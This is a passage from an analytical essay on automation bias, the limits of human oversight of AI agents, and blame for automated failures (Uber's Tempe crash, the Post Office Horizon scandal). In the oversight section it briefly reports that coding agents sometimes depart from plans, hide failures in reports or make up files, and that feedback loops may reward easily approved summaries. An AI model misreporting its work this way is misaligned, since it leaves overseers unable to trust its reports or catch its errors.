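On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They answered this question after the flights, however, so some may have been explaining their inattention rather than describing its cause. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka suggested that people like to take shortcuts.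 She and her colleagues also compared the effect to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort at a task when others share it.

Professionals make commission errors too. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could look for five other signs of fire. According to Aviation Today, almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

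People may also be unable to say afterwards whether they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who explained their decisions after a simulated flight tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful people may just be more likely to feel accountable.

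### Why an order to check may not help

Skitka also reports a second experiment, in which 144 students did the same kind of task alone or in pairs. In training, researchers told some students that they must verify every instruction, and half saw the word "Verify" next to each one. None of these measures, including having a second person watch the screen, significantly reduced either kind of error. Students whose training described the two errors and how to avoid them did follow fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.6 compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

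Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can lead organisations to misunderstand such errors. They tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Someone may check as instructed and still fail to act on what they see.

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo Cars experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. People supervised a semi-autonomous car on a test track for half an hour, during which the automation worked well. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (almost 30%) hit the object while looking at it. Neither explaining the system's limits beforehand nor reminding drivers to watch the road prevented this. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

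Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away from the road more when the car steers itself. The Volvo result suggests that a camera that makes drivers look back at the road would solve only part of the problem. Drivers can watch an obstacle approach and still expect the car to brake. By the time they see that it isn't braking, they may be too close to stop.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

A cockpit aid or a driving system advises on a narrow range of matters, but a chatbot will answer almost any question and explain its answer fluently. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use such answers. They describe "cognitive surrender", where a person adopts an AI's answer as their own judgement with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it.

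In three experiments, 1,372 people each worked on seven puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who makes this check can reject the obvious answer within seconds.

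In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The first row of the table shows how this affected their results, including on puzzles where they did not open it.

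| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct with accurate AI | Correct with faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Some of this increase was justified, since the chatbot's correct answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. But average accuracy rose by only five or six points, about half as much as confidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

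The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that a faulty chatbot made people's answers worse. It is harder to tell how they arrived at those answers. Across all three experiments, when people consulted a faulty chatbot, they gave its wrong answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender. But people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who agreed with the chatbot might have made the same mistake without it. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

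The fall in accuracy, about 14 points over all puzzles, is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people did not open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

### What reduced the effect

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without the reward and feedback rejected 20%. The group with the reward and feedback also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers.

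The reward and feedback seem to have made people reason better in general, without doing much to protect them from bad advice. Shaw and Nave conclude more strongly that these measures reduced cognitive surrender. But the table shows that people with the reward and feedback also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. Compared with that result, they scored about 19 points lower when the chatbot was faulty, while the other group scored only about 12 points lower. The gap in scores between accurate and faulty advice was also almost as large with the reward and feedback (36 points) as without them (38). The comparison with scores without the chatbot is rough, because each person solved only one such puzzle. The researchers also introduced the reward and feedback together, so nobody can say which one helped.

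The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6% of puzzles right, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the time limit. They got 71.3% right when the chatbot was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% without a limit, so the gap between accurate and faulty advice stayed about the same. Once people had consulted the chatbot, the time limit did not make them more likely to follow a wrong answer (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). In general, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

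Shaw and Nave use these results to support a larger theory that AI is a third system of thought, alongside quick intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary from the business school where both work, describes this third system as no less influential in today's decisions than the other two. Experiments with one type of puzzle and a rigged adviser cannot establish that, and most of their results also fit the older idea of commission errors.

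### When agreeing is reasonable

Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot in the first experiment would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone. A chatbot that nobody had rigged would presumably have been right much more often. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a system with a better record may even be the best policy.

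The flight experiment supports the same conclusion. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that people without the aid did better, but according to the figures in the NASA report, they did so only where the aid failed. People with the aid made about 11 more correct responses at the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer at the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake at one of those 12 events mattered almost twice as much as a mistake elsewhere. In a real cockpit it easily could, for example if the missed event was a fire.

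Rejecting more advice does not always help either. Suppose an adviser is right 95 times out of 100, and someone follows its right and wrong answers at the same rates as people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. They would reject about seven of the 95 right answers and one of the five wrong ones. Even if they corrected that one, they would finish with 89 right answers instead of 95. People would probably reject fewer right answers from a better adviser, but rejecting advice improves the results only if the errors they catch outweigh the right answers they reject.

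A person who follows a usually correct adviser isn't necessarily making a mistake, but their approval misleads anyone who takes it for a second opinion. If a doctor signs every report from a diagnostic tool that is right 95% of the time, the signed reports are also right 95% of the time. A colleague who sees the signature may think that the doctor and the tool reached the same conclusion independently, and may skip a test they would otherwise have ordered.

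### More requests than anyone can check

People who intend to check everything may not have the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. It reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For every eight hours OpenAI's research staff work, AI agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents were still doing less than the humans. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

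Suppose an agent asks for approval 120 times an hour, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking everything would take three hours of work every hour. One person working without pause could check 40 requests an hour, or a third of them. If a proper check catches 90% of errors, and errors are spread evenly over the requests, this person would catch about 30% of all errors.

In general, if *n* requests arrive each hour, a check takes *t* seconds and a check catches a share *q* of errors, then one person catches at most

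*q* × 3,600 / (*n* × *t*)

of all errors, as long as there are too many requests to check them all. Here that is 0.9 × 3,600 / (120 × 90) = 0.3.

The person can catch more errors by choosing which requests to check. If 70% of the errors are in the riskiest-looking third of requests, checking only that third catches 63% of all errors. But this works only if the person can recognise a risky request without examining it. They could instead spend 30 seconds on every request, but this is better than spending 90 seconds on a random third only if a 30-second look catches more than 30% of errors.

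A more reliable agent may not solve the problem. Suppose 2% of the 120 requests an hour contain an error. That makes 2.4 errors an hour, of which about 1.7 get past the reviewer. Now suppose a new version makes half as many errors per request but works twice as fast, so it sends 240 requests an hour. It still makes 2.4 errors an hour, but the reviewer can examine only a sixth of the requests and catches 15% of the errors. About two errors an hour now get through, up from 1.7.

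The reviewer must also deal with the requests they cannot examine. Leaving these unanswered makes the agent stop and wait, so the organisation loses the speed it wanted. If the reviewer approves them instead, the log records 120 approvals an hour but not that two-thirds of them were guesses.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes that the reviewer checks the last request of the day as carefully as the first. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Similarly, The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at a US technology company, where a surge in productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

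### The claim that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and not only through temporary fatigue. A person has to supervise an agent while it runs, they argue, because checking only its final output misses errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. The supervisor must follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and the results it gets, often while doing their own work. This is too much to keep in mind, so supervisors turn to shortcuts. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skill they would need to judge it, which makes them depend even more on shortcuts.

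Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple faults. A 2026 workshop paper by Carlos Rafael Catalan and colleagues, whose title begins "I'm not reading all of that", provides early evidence that engineers mostly rely on quick, intuitive thinking when they use coding agents.

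Both shortcuts are usually reasonable but fail in the cases that matter. An agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research showing that agents sometimes hide failures in their reports or make up files. Tests cover only the problems somebody thought to test for.

These studies support the claim that developers often review agents' work superficially. As Mitchell and colleagues describe them, the studies do not follow the same developers over months to see whether overseeing agents makes them worse at it. The argument that it does depends on research from other fields, where the evidence is mixed. One source is the Polish colonoscopy study, which later studies have not confirmed so far. Another is an experiment in which people who wrote essays with an AI system showed less connectivity between parts of the brain. But people who do less of the writing might well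 use their brains less during the task without any lasting harm. It is therefore plausible that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, but this is less well established than the claim that they have too much to check.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired overseer is likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more summaries of this kind, even if nobody intends it, and the next tired overseer will find them even easier to approve. This loop is a prediction, but there is evidence for one part of it, since users tend to prefer and trust AI models that agree with them.

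### Three replies and how well they hold up

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second reason is more convincing, because experience with an agent helps only as long as the agent keeps failing in the same ways. They also mention users who say that supervising agents is dull and hard to concentrate on, but this is weaker evidence, since people who are happy with a tool have less reason to write about their attention.

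Other critics expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired person still has to read them, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a wrong answer more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed most of the faulty answers, which came with explanations.

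The third reply is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them closely. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated this yet and that safety rules require oversight now. They add that training on people's preferences could make matters worse if those people reward agreeable answers. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight today, but agents could still eventually make so few errors that careless approval would do little harm. That would require errors per request to fall faster than the number of requests rises.

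Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as planted errors and compulsory breaks, but they concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

### What Google DeepMind's 88% measures

One widely reported figure seems to show that people are still closely involved. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote more than three-quarters of its production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that agents handled 11.9% of proposed changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and that a person checked every change before release.

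The 88% is evidently the remainder after those 11.9%. It counts changes in which a person played some part, however small. Google DeepMind published it in an assessment of whether AI was speeding up its own research. The figure is relevant to that question because, if most changes still need a person, the company cannot speed up its work simply by running more agents.

The figure is also some evidence that engineers do more than approve. Redirecting an agent usually requires noticing that it is going wrong or having information it lacks, so an engineer who had stopped paying attention would be less likely to do it.

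But the figure does not distinguish an engineer who found a fault the agent had missed from one who told the agent to try again after a failed test. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment directed an agent as it built a whole website, so by this standard they contributed to all of it. They still understood their code much less well than students who had written more of their code themselves.

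When an agent makes a change alone, the check before release may be the only time a person looks at the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that developers then reviewed it. Reviewing a change could mean spending an hour on it or only glancing at the test results. Google DeepMind could find out what its engineers understand by asking them what Balepur and colleagues asked the students, such as what the program would do if a particular line were different.

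## Blame without control

If an engineer approves an AI agent's code without understanding it and the code later causes an accident, investigators will find the engineer's name on the approval. Responsibility usually comes with a job title, a contract or a signature, and none of these changes when a machine takes over the work. People can therefore still be blamed for the work after control of it has passed to the machine and its designers.

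### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gave the name "moral crumple zone" to the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding in a crash and absorbing the force. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when it fails.

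News coverage can blame people for events they could not control. Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A later Associated Press story began with the operators' failure to understand what was happening in the reactor and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed.

Formal rules can have the same effect. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, although the autopilot now does most of the flying. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under the certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot of Air France 447 did not malfunction when it disconnected, so only the crew could have failed. The certification covered the software but not how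 the software and pilots worked together.

Blaming operators for failures they could not control can keep a system opaque. Once an organisation has settled on operator error, it can retrain or replace the operator. This is usually cheaper than finding out what the machine did, but it leaves the machine unchanged and no better understood.

Elish does not think operators are blamed for every failure. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, but the technicians who ran it largely escaped blame. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' complaints of pain were also the only sign the technicians had that the machine had malfunctioned. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong.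 People may therefore be most likely to be blamed when they have a little control, because others can then imagine them preventing the accident.

Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly American, and not about legal liability. Calling blame misplaced also requires judging how much control the person really had, which is difficult in one of her examples.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

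On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

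| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, which it soon expects to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
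| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The software had tracked her all along, but it discarded the record of where she had been each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

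Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but the software did not alert the operator that it was waiting. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software switched this off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

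### The driver's fault and the job's

There is a good case that Vasquez was at fault. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber banned phone use and trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. She had completed the same route 73 times.

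The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car was 243 feet away when it left a bend, the point where the driver's attention would normally return to the road ahead. At the braking rate the police measured, it needed about 70 feet to stop. That left about 2.6 seconds before the driver had to brake, so the two-second figure looks cautious.

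Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, which would also have taken her eyes off the road, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

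Her lawyers also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each vehicle. It then had one person both watch the road and record unusual events, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber had evidence that its own operators were bad at it. Its occasional checks of the in-car video, usually after someone reported a problem, caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos.

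Watching the road might not have been enough either, since some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment hit obstacles they were looking at. The NTSB's figure of two to four seconds depends on the driver realising that the car will not brake.

Vasquez could respond to a clear request to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Her warning before the car hit Herzberg was 0.2 seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, describes the car as Level 3 and questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But a Level 3 user may look away until the car signals them to take over, while Uber required Vasquez to watch constantly. Her time to respond therefore began when Herzberg became visible, not when the alert sounded.

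Both arguments hold up because they concern different decisions. Vasquez had the authority and skill to stop the car, and she would probably have had the time if she had not looked away, so Elish's term fits her only partly. But Uber could not reasonably expect every operator to stay attentive on every shift, and it had removed most of the safeguards against inattention.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax regulation of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and the criminal case was much narrower. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the evidence in place of the local office, which had previously worked with Uber, and found "no basis for criminal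 liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber fixed the system even though Vasquez was blamed for the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software remember an object's path when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

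The publicity, the state's suspension of Uber's tests and a federal investigation with access to the car's data all put pressure on the company. Blaming a person is more likely to shield a system from scrutiny when no outsider can demand its records.

### The Post Office's missing money

For years, no outsider had that kind of access to Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Subpostmasters were formally in charge of their branches, but they could not inspect the software and central records behind a shortfall, which made them passengers with respect to their own accounts.

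Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000 and won in 2007. The court also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

The rules of evidence made it hard to challenge the figures. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence a subpostmaster needed to rebut that presumption.

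This presumption can be unsafe even when the system is very reliable. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts also cause 14 shortfalls a year, half the subpostmasters with a shortfall are innocent. The presumption is correct for almost all accounts, but courts see only the accounts with shortfalls, where it is wrong about half the time.

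Making subpostmasters pay for shortfalls also weakened the Post Office's reason to look for faults. Suppose a fault creates 200 false shortfalls a year, averaging £1,000 each, and would cost £50,000 to find. No money is missing, so if the subpostmasters pay, the organisation gains £200,000 a year. It would have to spend £50,000 to lose that income, so it has a financial reason not to investigate, even if nobody intends to cheat anyone.

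Fear of blame could also hide the errors. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, saw a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later signed accounts she knew were wrong and pleaded guilty to false accounting. Signed accounts like hers made it look as if subpostmasters agreed with Horizon's figures.

In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to court, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. In its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), Williams calls the ordeal "disastrous" and describes both people who had to answer for small sums and people who were wrongly imprisoned.

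News reports give slightly different versions of the inquiry's figures. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, with 50 to 60 people not convicted and 236 sent to prison. Williams also found a "real possibility" that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. He concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known the original system could make errors, yet the organisation went on treating its data as accurate.

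Horizon fits Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone better than Tempe does, but it lacks the conditions she thinks make one likely. There was no single, highly publicised accident, and the subpostmasters, like the Therac-25 technicians, often could not tell that the machine was at fault. The subpostmasters took the blame anyway, because the Post Office held them liable under its reading of their contracts and the courts presumed that the computer was working correctly, before anyone had properly examined the software.

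The inquiry has taken longer than Williams expected. In July, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes were still some months from completion. He had begun sending the legally required warnings to people and institutions he might criticise, and planned to publish all five together.

The police have 53 people of interest and had interviewed 13 of them under caution by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say they need almost twice as many investigators to do so. A 2024 Act of Parliament has overturned 611 convictions, and claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress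 system* (2026). Fujitsu had not contributed to the cost.

Reform of the evidence rule has also been slow. The Ministry of Justice did not formally ask for views on changing the presumption until January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's findings. It suggested exempting routine digital evidence, such as text messages and photographs, from any new rule. Otherwise, prosecutors might have to prove that every phone and camera worked.

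### Measuring the feeling of control

Courts and employers judge from the outside how much control a person had. Psychologists also study how much control people feel they have. They call this the sense of agency, the experience of making things happen through one's own actions.

People's answers to direct questions may reflect what they think they ought to feel, so researchers often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When someone acts deliberately, the act and its effect seem closer together in time than they really are. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key whenever they liked, which produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. The participants watched a fast-moving clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Compared with their reports when each event occurred alone, the key press seemed 15 milliseconds later and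 the tone 46 milliseconds earlier. The perceived interval was therefore

250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds.

In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made people's fingers twitch. The twitch seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, which stretched the perceived interval to 308 milliseconds.

Bruno Berberian, Haggard and two colleagues applied this measure to automation in 2012. Their participants supervised a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. The level of automation ranged from participants choosing and entering the manoeuvre themselves to the autopilot doing everything while they watched. Participants estimated the time between the command and the signal that it had worked. As automation increased, the interval seemed longer, which means the binding weakened. Participants also reported feeling less in control.

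The main doubt is whether binding measures agency. In 2012 Marc Buehner found that it also occurred when a machine rather than a person caused the effect. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who only watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in the two groups when they saw matching events. Binding may therefore reflect a general tendency to perceive causes and effects as close together in time.

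This makes Berberian's result harder to interpret. More automation gave participants less to do, so their time estimates may have changed because their own movements no longer marked the start of the interval. Their direct reports of feeling less in control don't depend on the binding measure, but they may simply reflect an accurate understanding that the autopilot was doing the work. The experiment also did not test whether people who felt less in control were slower to step in when the autopilot made a mistake.

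## When it is reasonable to rely on a machine one does not understand

Someone who feels less in control while an autopilot flies the aircraft may be right about that and still be safer. Millions of people board planes that they could not fly, and few of them are being unreasonable. An objection to being a passenger therefore has to explain what is wrong with it. A strong version has three premises:

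1. To control a system, a person must be able to foresee what their interventions will do.
2. Opacity takes that ability away.
3. Control is worth keeping even where the machine performs better.

If all three premises are true, people should refuse to hand important tasks to machines they don't understand, however well those machines work. The first premise restates one of the four requirements for being an active participant. The foresight required can be very coarse, though. For example, a worker who hits a stop button only needs to know that the robot's arm will stop. The other two premises, about opacity and the value of control, are easier to doubt.

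### Predicting a machine without understanding it

People can often predict what something will do without understanding how it works. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who cannot inspect a dog's brain but learns from small cues what the dog is doing and what it will probably do next. An operator can learn which conditions a system can handle and how it behaves near its limits. The driver who took over whenever a painted line ran under a concrete barrier had this kind of knowledge.

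But a supplier can retrain a system overnight, whereas a dog stays much the same from one day to the next. Learned systems can also fail without any cue that a user would recognise. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a small, colourful printed patch, designed by researchers, that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. Someone who had watched a classifier label ordinary photographs correctly for a year would have had no reason to expect this. The second premise is too strong, but experience of an opaque system supports predictions only in conditions like those the user has already seen.

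People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of these devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for devices than for facts, stories or procedures.

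If people cannot explain how a flush toilet works, a rule against using anything one doesn't understand would forbid most household objects. The same result also means that an operator who feels sure of understanding a system, and of being able to step in, may be wrong without knowing it.

### Thinking less and trusting others

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead thought people should aim to think less about what they do. He wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people extend "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". In the full passage, reproduced by Today in Science History, he compares acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

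Wood and Rebera likewise treat judgement as a limited resource. They imagine a military commander who can direct a defence herself for now, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles and save her judgement for other decisions. Even so, they think that the default should be not to use an opaque system, and that someone who understands too little about it to set sensible limits should not use it at all.

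Whitehead was writing about mathematical notation, as the longer extract in Schneider (2018), in *QOTD*, shows. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper doesn't think about why the digits shift to the left, but they once learned the method and can check the answer another way, by subtracting 3 × 36 from 50 × 36. Whitehead's argument for relying on operations without thinking about them is stronger when people could think them through if necessary than when nobody present could. Saving thought for decisive moments also works only if people notice those moments and can still think them through, and the experiments on monitoring and lost skill give reason to doubt both.

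A 1985 argument by the philosopher John Hardwig is stronger because it concerns things that people could never have checked. As Koskinen explains it, large research teams produce results that no single member can fully justify. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it partly by trusting the others. If it were always unreasonable to rely on what one cannot check, much of modern science would be unreasonable too.

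Koskinen doubts that this argument extends to AI. An instrument can disappoint, but it cannot betray someone's trust and have to answer for it, as a colleague can. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that nobody can fill this role for large learned systems, because even the developers cannot fully grasp how the system reaches its results. Hardwig's argument therefore applies much better to an airline passenger than to a radiologist who relies on an opaque scanning tool.

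### Reliability without insight

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that a person can be justified in believing a computer's results without following its steps. The paper builds on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. It borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker can rely on the first machine without knowing how it works.

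Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and name four grounds for thinking one reliable:

- Tests show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Different models of the same thing give the same result.
- The method has a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts vouch for it, which is fairly weak evidence alone because experts have their own quirks.

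Durán later extended the account to algorithms in general.

Unlike standard reliabilism, this version also requires researchers to have reasons for trusting the checks. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may depend on a random starting arrangement, so its results are worthless if the random number generator is faulty. Someone has to check the generator, and then someone has to check that check. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, it ends when somebody understands a check well enough to vouch for it, or when people stop checking.

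Koskinen accepts that this is how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. A reading from a reliable instrument is just as likely to be true even if nobody is responsible for the instrument. But someone has to notice when the instrument's track record no longer applies and withdraw the instrument, which the Post Office failed to do with Horizon.

A track record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system has an independent probability *p* of failing on each use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So 1,000 faultless voyages are good evidence that a ferry's navigation system fails less than three times in 1,000, but it might still fail once in 1,000, or about every 500 days if the ferry sails twice a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would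 take about three million faultless voyages, in similar conditions and without an update that changed the system.

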